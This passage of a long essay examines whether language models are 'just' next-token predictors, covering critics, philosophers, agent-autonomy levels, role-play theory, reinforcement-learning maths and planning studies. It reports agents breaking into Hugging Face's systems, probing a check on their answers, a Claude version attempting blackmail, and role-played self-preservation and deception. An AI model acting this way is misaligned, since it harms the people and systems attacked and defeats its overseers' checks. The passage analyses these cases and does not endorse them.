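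Bender has argued this for years. *Media*, her list of articles and press appearances, includes a Dutch interview from August 2023 whose headline describes apocalyptic visions of AI as marketing. Duran (2026) introduces a podcast with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026) presents Bender and Gebru as opponents of "breathless hype" about superintelligence, and gives as an example Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos finds weaknesses in software better than most security experts.

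A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it, so outsiders have good reason to ask for proof. But a motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos is good publicity, and independent experts can test it by giving the model and a group of professionals the same software and comparing the results.

The explanation also fits some speakers better than others. Jacob Coxon issued his warnings after leaving Anthropic, when he no longer had its products to sell. Companies can also have the opposite incentive, since a firm that wants to avoid strict safety rules would benefit if politicians believed its models were harmless text predictors.

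### From "no intent" to "no danger"

Defenders of the parrot description disagree most about loss of control. The TechCentral.ie column discussed earlier concludes that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. The 2021 paper does not discuss loss of control, and its list of harms shows that it does not treat intent as necessary for danger. Salvaggio's reading is about what the text is grounded in and does not make the column's inference either. Mitchell rejects that inference outright.

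Bender's position is harder to classify. According to El País, her book with Hanna argues both that AI is not really intelligent and that there is no reason to think it could cause an apocalypse, which could look like the same step. In the El Español interview, however, she mainly objects to the idea of all-powerful machines, which she calls fiction. That is a claim about what the systems can do, and it needs different evidence from the claim that they have no intentions. Current or future models that cannot carry out long, complicated tasks without help are unlikely to escape anyone's control, whether or not they have minds. But the octopus argument is no reason to think more capable models would be safe, because it concerns what a system understands.

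Companies can be responsible for their systems without being able to control them, just as a dam's owner is responsible for the flood if the dam bursts but cannot stop the water. One can agree with Bender that the law should hold companies to account and still want to know whether they could stop their systems in time. A government worried about loss of control would also have to regulate companies, for example by requiring them to test their models or to keep a working means of shutting them down.

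## The case that "just" is a mistake and makes people less careful

Critics of the word "just" argue that it rests on bad reasoning, and many add that it makes people less careful. For example, a government that thought of language models as mere autocomplete might see no reason to test them for loss of control. Critics have defended the first claim in detail but have mostly assumed the second.

### What later training adds

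In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper criticizes a June 2025 *Atlantic* article by Tyler Austin Harper, which said that language models write by making statistically informed guesses about which word is likely to come next. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers.

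To show what a pure text predictor does, Piper installed GPT-2 with no training beyond pretraining and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the phrase like a passage from a history book, inventing a president who resigned and someone's election to Congress in 1887. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued the text instead of following the instruction. Today's chatbots answer the question because developers have trained them further. GPT-2 is also a very weak predictor, as Piper admits, so further training explains only part of the difference.

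One reader objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that further training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. His first point is right as a claim about mechanism, and Piper's cleverest example does not refute it. She asked a chatbot for grammatical but very surprising text and got it. She asks how a machine that can only produce the likeliest token could also produce the unlikeliest. But a strange sentence is what one should expect after a request for surprising text.

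Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that one can accept the reader's point about mechanism and still reject "just". Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children began playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it for that use. The philosophers consider WD-40 still only a water displacer, though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company developed it to displace water from machine parts and seems never to have changed the basic product for its new use. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers have retrained them to answer questions and give advice. The philosophers also ask why anyone who reduces a model to token prediction should stop there, since the same reasoning would reduce it to multiplying numbers.

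### Alexander's argument from levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that trained it with what it does when it runs. He compares a language model with a person at each level.

| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
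| What shaped the system | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | A company seeking profit |
| What it was trained to do | Predict what the senses will report next | Predict the next token |
| What it does when it runs | Uses knowledge of the world, or carries the one in a sum | Uses whatever knowledge and methods training produced |

Evolution could not store a person's native language or their mother's face in the genome, so it produced brains that learn. AI companies also relied on learning, because they could not write down everything a model needs to know.

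The comparison between the two kinds of learning depends on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Someone facing a tiger can predict the next moment better if they know that tigers pounce, so learning to predict also means learning about tigers. Alexander calls this a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction.

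A person doing a sum, however, thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or what they will hear next. Alexander argues that a model's training objective likewise leaves open what happens inside it. His example is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that count with the line's usual length. A separate signal for each possible count would take 100 numbers for a line of 100 characters, while a single number would be too imprecise. According to Alexander, who calls his own explanation half-hearted, Claude instead represents the count as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions and makes the comparison by rotating such curves.

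The comparison with the brain is weaker in one respect, because a language model's predictions become its output, whereas a person's predictions about what they will see are not usually what they say. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes a running model more literally than "next-sensation predictor" describes a person. But even if predictive coding turned out to be wrong, the example of evolution would still support the distinction between levels. As Alexander points out, a monk who takes a vow of celibacy does so with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Knowing what a process selected for does not tell us everything its products will do. For a similar reason, *against llm reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends caution in claiming that models will never be able to do something or that something cannot happen inside them.

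Alexander's argument shows only that the training objective cannot settle whether language models think. None of this shows that they do, since a spell-checker also has a history, a purpose and inner workings.

### "Justaism" and its premises

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this way of dismissing AI "Justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" gigantic autocomplete or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that an AI takeover is science fiction or a cynical distraction from present harms. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, objects that whether AI could take over is an empirical question, while whether it "truly thinks" is a philosophical one, and that either could be true without the other. When someone commented on his blog that GPT only seems to learn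 and interpret sentences, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization, implying that its effects would be real either way.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine two versions of Justaism. The more common one starts from the training objective:

1. Developers train language models only to predict the next token.
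2. Training on such a simple objective cannot produce anything as complex as thought.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

They reject both premises. The first is now often false because developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although Hussain and colleagues note that pretraining still uses most of the data and computing power. They answer the second by pointing out that people would be "just next-child producers" by the same standard. They concede that our ancestors lived in a richer environment than a collection of text, and that competition for resources may have helped thought to develop. But people wrote most of the training text with aims in mind, and a model predicting one side's next offer in a negotiation, for instance, will do better if it represents what that side wants. They think it is still an open question how far prediction can lead towards thought.

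The other version says that a language model is just a machine:

1. Thought is by definition a human capacity.
2. Language models are not human.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

This argument is valid, but Hussain and colleagues think the definition in its first premise is too restrictive to be useful. Research on animals made progress when scientists stopped reserving emotion and self-awareness for humans. Some people take a milder view and demand very strong evidence, because humans readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a danger, but point to an opposite bias, which is that people tend to rely on human advisers even when an algorithm performs as well or better. The researchers recommend naming the capacity in question and applying the same test to people and machines.

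They do not claim that language models think, and they explicitly exempt Bender and Koller from the charge of Justaism, because Bender and Koller use the octopus argument to explain what a text-only model lacks and why.

Deflationary explanations sometimes succeed. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that such an explanation has to compete with the explanation in terms of a mind and be the better of the two. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" is predicting a token, but it may also be doing arithmetic, so the two explanations don't compete. "It only repeats the kind of thing people write" is therefore a poor reason to deny that a model can add. It is a reasonable reply when a chatbot reports a feeling, such as enjoying a conversation, because the training text contains many descriptions of enjoyment, and these could explain the chatbot's words without any feeling behind them.

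### Denials that no evidence could change

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues that some sceptics are already sure that a certain kind of being or machine cannot be intelligent. When it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, they call that mere imitation, and no further performance could change their minds.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston. Printers refused to publish her poems because they did not believe an African woman could have written them. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", without indicating what poem would have persuaded him. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the wrongs involved.

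Gilestro applies the same criticism to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". He reads Floridi as defining intelligence to require processing meaning, and as describing language models as processing only form. It follows that language models are not intelligent, but no test result can count against that conclusion unless Floridi explains how to tell whether a system is processing meaning. Gilestro says he would withdraw the criticism if someone supplied such a criterion.

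Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows the problem. Let *E* be the claim that a model has "real understanding", and *D* anything we might observe about its behaviour or inner workings:

P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

Suppose a model with real understanding and one without it would behave identically and have identical inner workings. Then the fraction in the first pair of square brackets is 1 for every possible observation, so someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the model understands will still have those odds after any number of experiments.

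A belief may be true even if evidence cannot change it. Gilestro sets consciousness aside and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A sceptic who defines it differently could accept all his evidence and still disagree with him. Gilestro also accepts scepticism about particular capacities, such as whether a model's words are properly connected to the world, when the sceptics say what would persuade them.

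He asks sceptics to imagine that language models keep improving, and to say when they would admit that the models were doing more than mimicry. They should name a test that someone could run and that would count equally for a human or an animal, and they should choose it before seeing the results.

Deflationists can meet this challenge. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died. A deflationist could promise to accept that a model reasons about such stories if it solves altered riddles written after its training ended as reliably as familiar ones. The BERT experiment was a test of this kind, and the model lost its advantage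 once the misleading cues were gone.

But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. A fair test therefore needs a human comparison group, and its designers must decide in advance how different a riddle has to be to count as new.

A model may pass a test that sceptics have named, as chatbots now do with the request about the bear, which the octopus could not answer. Sceptics who still want to use behaviour as evidence then need to name another request that a text-only model could not handle.

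### What good prediction requires

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in the debate about AI risk, in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a model would have to work out how the professor understood the question, what the professor knows and how they would apply it. A model that could predict a new answer the first time it appeared would have to be at least as good at that piece of physics as the professor.

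This argument is about what very accurate prediction would require, not what any particular model has learned. A model can lower its penalty in training by imitating the way professors talk, even if it gets the physics wrong. To find out how much a model has learned about the world, researchers have to look inside it. Gilestro describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody had shown the model a board, but the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. In another study, researchers recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from models trained on text.

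Gilestro grants that a representation can help a system predict without amounting to understanding. Even so, a system with an accurate map can use it to plan a route.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that later training changes a model's output. A swear word may be the most likely ending to a dirty joke, but a chatbot will often give a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

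These arguments are right that "it only predicts tokens" does not imply "it cannot do serious harm", since an agent that deletes the wrong files also produces its commands by predicting tokens. But they do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims about what AI systems would pursue and whether anyone could stop them.

### Whether the phrase makes people less careful

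The claim that people who accept the phrase take less care is a separate, psychological one. Piper calls the phrase reassuring and says that, if true, it would justify dismissing warnings about AIs that act against human interests. In Aaronson's account, believers in Justaism go on to dismiss the idea of an AI takeover. Like Lin, both offer arguments and impressions rather than measurements. Showing that an inference is invalid does not show how many people make it or whether they act on it.

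For the phrase to reduce precautions, people would have to believe it, conclude that models can do less, worry less about some particular harm and then behave less cautiously. Any of these steps can fail. Bender, for example, accepts the parrot description but wants stricter laws.

Scientific publishing is another counterexample, because deflationary wording there helps to justify precautions. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and the publishers' policies Lin examines stress that authors should disclose AI use and verify citations. Lin sees the "just autocomplete" misconception in the association's wording, because it ignores systems that look up sources and check their answers. He complains that the policies direct attention to the wrong places, for example by warning about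 copied passages but saying less about ideas paraphrased without credit. A deflationary description may therefore make people more careful about one danger while they neglect another.

People who use the phrase might also be less worried for some other reason. In Piper's experience, how seriously people take AI depends mostly on whether their work has led them to use it. If she is right, those who have never watched an agent complete a long task may be more inclined both to call models autocomplete and to dismiss the risks. A survey could then find that people who believe models are just autocomplete worry less, even if the phrase itself had no effect.

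Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a framing experiment, randomly assigning people to different descriptions. One group might read that an agent "only predicts the next word", while another reads the same sentence without "only". Both groups would then decide whether the agent may delete files without asking permission. That decision would measure how careful people are more directly than asking them how worried they feel.

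## The view that models lack minds but can still act dangerously

Some critics of the AI industry who agree that language models have no minds are still alarmed by what companies let the models do. One is Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper and now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. In March 2026 she published a post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 definition was about language models, and people now use "AI" for much larger systems in which a language model is one component, so the title does not retract the definition. Salvaggio recommends her post in *On Flocks*, on his website Cybernetic Forests, and says it contains more than its headline. Mitchell still does not expect human-like machines. The headline of OODA Loop's *Margaret Mitchell*, a short notice of an interview with her, gives her view of artificial general intelligence as "just vibes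 and snake oil".

### Handing control to a model

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) argues that giving an AI agent more control increases the risks to people. Philosophers usually explain an action by the beliefs and desires of whoever performs it. The paper points out that AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of this kind, and doubts that they have genuine agency. It therefore ranks systems by how much of the program the model's output controls.

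| Level | What the model's output determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program, which only displays the text | People |
| Router | Which of two ready-made paths the program takes | People decide how each function works, the system when it runs |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | People decide what the functions do, the system how to use them |
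| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | People decide which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | The system |

Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could write code that opens a connection they had not foreseen. Mistakes also matter more at the higher levels. A false sentence in a chat harms someone only if they rely on it, but the same error early in a long task can spoil every later step. Actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. An agent that works through the same screens as a human user can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm.

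Mitchell and her colleagues reached these conclusions by reviewing research and product descriptions and sorting the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They did not count accidents, so their finding that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement. To show why human checks matter, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error.

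The paper is less clear about which systems it would rule out. The table classes any agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents many programmers now use. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent that can only access one folder might be acceptable. In a May 2025 interview, *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (Institute for Security and Technology), Mitchell made a more modest complaint, that companies were deploying agents without corresponding advances in security and privacy.

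### Why Salvaggio admits that agents are useful

Salvaggio's essay on "stochastic flocks" extends the parrot comparison to agents, describing a flock as a system in which many language model outputs feed into one another. The essay responds to a widely read article by Dan Kagan-Kans, who argued that "AI-as-autocomplete" may have been defensible in 2023 but no longer was, and that the political left was ignoring what AI could do. Salvaggio replies that the serious criticism, of biased systems, working conditions and environmental harm, never depended on AI being useless. In *On Flocks* he adds a practical reason to concede that AI can be useful. Someone who has found a real use for a coding agent may listen to an argument about its hidden harms, so critics gain nothing by insisting that it doesn't work.

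The concession also helps critics see new problems, because people give more work to software that usually succeeds. Salvaggio imagines a household budget calculator that works for the single man who made it but leaves a single mother with overdraft fees. A small town might use an agent to write a rubbish collection scheduler, and only later discover that the program sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet it deletes every night. He calls such programs "slopware", meaning that people produce them faster than anyone can properly review them.

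Errors could accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects the failures, then 20 steps in a row succeed 82% of the time and 100 steps only 37%. Real agents can do better because they can test their code and rewrite it until it works, as Salvaggio acknowledges. But a test only catches the errors it is designed to detect, so the scheduler might pass every test its author thought of and still contain errors.

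Others have criticized the metaphor. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) points out that a flock of starlings has no leader, whereas some agent systems have a layer of software that coordinates the rest. Bender disliked the opening claim of Salvaggio's essay, that AI technology is advancing, and asked him which systems he meant and how he measured the advance. Salvaggio answered that he meant language models, and mainly the experience of using them. He came to doubt whether "flock" was the right word for agents, partly because of Mitchell's post, but he used it again in August 2026.

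### Played characters with real effects

The parrot comparison does not explain why a system without desires would threaten someone or appear to protect itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that the model is playing a character. Before a user's first message, the software gives the model a short description of a helpful assistant, often with a sample conversation. The model then continues the text as such a character would probably speak, but the conversation can shift it into a different role. Science fiction contains many machines that attack humans to save themselves, so a model may continue a story about a threatened machine in the same way. According to the paper, there is "no-one at home", only a system playing a character who wants to survive.

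Unlike an actor with a script, the model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers.

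Regenerating replies can also help to distinguish three kinds of false statement:

- If the model is making something up, the answer varies from one attempt to the next.
- If it learned something that is out of date, such as who won the last World Cup, it gives much the same wrong answer each time.
- If it is playing a deceiver, the answer may also be stable, but it changes with what the listener knows. A model in the role of a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator could expose it by playing both buyers.

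A model that is only playing a character can still cause real harm. If it can send email or access a bank account, a user could lose money to a swindler it plays. Shanahan and his co-authors warn against taking comfort in their account, because a model playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat.

Their paper influenced the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote about agents in the *Economist* in 2026. Farrell and Shalizi compare language models to the singers of epic poetry whom scholars recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers recombined stock characters, phrases and situations instead of memorising thousands of lines, so every performance was different. A language model does something similar with nearly everything people have written and digitised, including mathematics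 and computer code. An agent also sends commands to other programs and adds the results to its story. If the story is about a hacker, the next line may be a working attack on another computer, and the agent continues the story using that computer's reply.

Farrell earlier took a more deflationary position. A reader's comment on his blog, Programmable Mutter, quotes him as writing that language models are made of story but cannot tell stories, because storytelling requires human intention. In the *Economist*, he and Shalizi describe agents as writing that can narrate itself and act out the narrative. They still reject the idea of a "machine god", but they no longer hold that a person is needed to complete the story.

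### The shared argument

These writers use different metaphors, but their reasoning has the same structure:

1. Whether an event is harmful depends on what it does to people, animals or property, and not on what caused it.
2. Tools let a model's outputs cause such events, for example by deleting a file or making a payment.
3. Some of those outputs will be harmful, because of an error, an outsider's manipulation or a role the model is playing.
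4. Therefore, a model with tools can do harm without having a mind.

In *Fable is very good, part 2*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) firmly rejects the idea of a "little guy" inside the model but accepts the second step, writing that "streams of tokens can really do things in this world". Azhar (2026) describes an older precedent for the conclusion in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*. In 1988 a student released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

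The argument is sound, but it shows only that harm is possible. How likely and how serious the harm is depends on the third step, which needs evidence about particular systems. The argument also does not show that models lack minds, since someone who believes they have minds could accept all four steps.

Denying that models have minds matters more when people discuss whom to blame and what to do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that software has no purposes apart from those its developers' specifications, incentives and tests give it. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reports both views. Dignum expects that discussing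 what a model "wants" will lead people to favour technical research on its behaviour, while discussing companies will lead them to favour compulsory testing and legal liability. She does not want the research to replace enforcement. Enforcement also depends on research, since a company can meet a strict testing requirement only if someone knows how to test for the behaviour.

### Whether the view can explain persistence

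A system that keeps working towards a goal after people have tried to stop it is more worrying than a single wrong command. If this view could explain only isolated harmful acts, it would explain little about loss of control.

Persistence alone does not require a mind. Mitchell and her colleagues mention a water clock from about 250 BCE with a regulator that kept the flow constant. It corrected every disturbance, but always in the same way. Persistence is more worrying when a system finds a new route after the old one is blocked. The agents' attack on Hugging Face is hard to describe as one bad output. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents were gathering information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

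Part of the explanation is that an agent's earlier text remains in its input. A chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't commit to an object, but Shanahan and his co-authors note that it could record one in a hidden monologue and then stick to it. Agents can record plans in the same way, so an agent that loses its notes should also lose its plan. Underwood (2026), in *The marionette theater of AI*, compares such agents to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, and observes that the agents sometimes fail to write things down.

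Farrell and Shalizi's account explains sudden changes better than it explains long, steady effort. They describe an agent that had apparently paused during the Hugging Face attack and rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message fits a familiar kind of story in which the hero receives an order and acts. But a system that switches roles so easily should also be easy to distract from a long task.

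In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, also on Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers favours words such as "perhaps", which keep an attempt going, over words that end it. OpenAI then gave the agents some tasks that no model had solved, with no way to quit. In his view, they kept searching because training had rewarded text that continued the search.

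This view can explain persistence, but it gives up part of the deflationary description. A system that responds to each obstacle by finding another way to reach a high score behaves as if it had a goal, even if it wants nothing. Shanahan and his co-authors admit that they wrote about models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and that such training may break down their distinction between the model and the characters it plays. The only part left is the claim that the system doesn't experience or intend anything, which would be little help to someone trying to stop it.

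### What the view predicts

Bender mostly warns about people who trust a text because they imagine a mind behind it. Mitchell thinks an agent can also do harm when nobody has read its output. Limiting what the agent can access might prevent that harm, but teaching users that there is no mind behind the words would not.

On this view, the same model should become more dangerous as it receives more permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Researchers could test the prediction by giving one model the same tasks with different sets of tools. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, would expect more capable models to be more dangerous even with the same permissions. The Hugging Face attack supports them on this point. Salvaggio describes how the agents got online through a weakness in software meant to fetch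 packages for them, so their skill gave them access that nobody had granted.

The role-play account also predicts that stories influence behaviour. After a version of Claude unexpectedly produced attempts at blackmail, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that is right, a model trained without such text should produce fewer threats, whereas if threats are simply an effective way to reach a goal, they should reappear whenever they would help. Farrell and Shalizi fear that the influence of stories will grow, because future models will learn from reports of what agents did in 2026.

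Salvaggio points out that a thousand agents are usually one model running a thousand times, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three agents check a piece of code, and each misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they are copies that overlook the same errors, all three will still miss one in ten.

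## Does next-token prediction still describe systems trained by reinforcement and given tools?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning or given tools still outputs one token at a time. But after reinforcement learning, its token probabilities no longer come only from learning to predict existing text, and with tools, the tokens it outputs can run commands. Whether "next-token predictor" still fits depends on whether the phrase refers to how the system produces text, what its developers trained it to do, or what it can do.

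### The two training objectives

In pretraining, the software searches for parameters that make the average penalty over a body of text as small as possible. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, derive this objective in detail. In simpler notation, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln pθ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's parameters, n is the number of tokens in the text and wₜ is the token at position t. The expression after "ln" is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, given all the earlier ones. Σ adds the logarithms for every position, and dividing by n gives their average. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign makes the result a penalty.

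This objective rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs in the text. Suppose half of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with "say". A model that gives "say" a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. Raising that probability to 0.9 would lower the penalty to 0.11 when the text continues with "say" but increase it to 2.30 when it doesn't, so the average would rise to 1.20.

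Reinforcement learning scores whole responses instead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common version, in which the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = E[r(y)] − β × D(pθ, p₀)

- y is a complete response that the model in training has produced, and r(y) is its reward, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
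- E[r(y)] is the expected reward, meaning the average over the responses the model would give.
- p₀ is the starting model and pθ is the model in training.
- D(pθ, p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. It is the average of ln[pθ(y)/p₀(y)] over the new model's responses, and it is zero if the two models are identical.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

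The first term rewards only high scores. Pretraining text matters only through the second term, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Without that term, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response.

### A worked example

Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective gives each response the probability

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

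where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's solutions to a maths problem are correct, that correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the correct solutions have a combined weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48. The wrong ones keep their weight of 0.99. The new probability of a correct solution is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 0.60.

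The next table shows why training would ideally stop there.

| Probability of a correct solution | Expected reward | β × divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (starting model) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The trained model solves the problem 60 times as often, but it has become worse at predicting text. If the starting model's 1% matched how often people get this problem right in writing, its average penalty for predicting whether the next written solution is correct would be 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the trained model. The trained model still assigns probabilities to tokens, but they are no longer meant to forecast any text. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, call what reinforcement adds to prediction "steering".

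Real training only approximates the formula. Some developers and researchers also leave out the divergence term, which removes the explicit reward for staying close to the starting model.

### Why the description sets no limit on behaviour

The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

By the rules of probability, any process that produces text can be described by the probability of each next token given the text so far. For example, with enough information about a system administrator who does her whole job by typing commands, someone could list the probability of each character she might type next, given everything on the screen so far. The list would describe her typing completely, whether or not she was secretly stealing from the company. So saying that a system outputs the next token according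 to a probability doesn't rule out any behaviour it can express in text.

The limits of language models come from their size, design and training. Gomes and Shyam point out that even the pretraining penalty is a poor guide to these limits. Larger models trained on more data reach a predictably lower penalty, but their scores on reasoning tests are much harder to predict from it. They conclude that the slogan about next tokens implies no fundamental limit on cognition, but add that this does not show what current models can do.

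The claim that a model "can" produce a certain text is also too weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, note that unless the software blocks some tokens, the usual final step of the calculation gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a probability above zero. A correct proof and a page of nonsense are both possible, so a useful claim has to include how likely each one is.

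When a model uses tools, its probabilities cover only part of what happens. If an agent searches for a file, the model determines how likely each search command is, but the result comes from the computer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent that has to look everything up must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search would not help, however many times it was done. Lin says more generally that this kind of loop between model and tools can work as a controller that makes decisions.

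*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the formula for the best possible model under reinforcement learning also holds for an agent's entire course through a task.

### Evidence of planning ahead

Some people take "it predicts the next word" to mean that the model considers nothing beyond the next word. Rhyming poetry is a good test of this, because to end a line well, a poet has to think of the ending early.

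In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model normally finished with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the model's features for "rabbit", which are patterns of internal activity associated with that word, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The model had apparently prepared both rhymes in advance. This result is better evidence of planning than a good rhyme alone, which a model might find only when it reaches the end of the line.

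Researchers have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for a different sound. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to end with the new rhyme. They also gave an unaltered model the words that the altered model had written just before the rhyme. The unaltered model returned to the original sound nearly 60% of the time, so those words alone often did not determine the ending.

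*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, small programs trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. At the line break, information about the coming rhyme was clearly present only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Hanna and Ameisen's intervention is the stronger test.

The most recent study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), found that altering features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in the open models it examined. But its method could only find features that directly help to write a rhyming word, so it may have missed plans that take another form.

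Nobody knows how far these results extend beyond poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar features for computer code and cooking and found none distinct enough to test, possibly because rhymes are so common on the web that models develop special features for them. Models might plan code in a way this technique cannot detect. On present evidence, some language models prepare a word several tokens before they output it, which is enough to reject the claim that language models never look ahead. An agent that works for hours would need to plan much further ahead, and studies of couplets can't show whether it does.

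### Whether reinforcement adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only made a model repeat things it could already do, the deflationary description would keep much of its force. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after training with automatically checked answers. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

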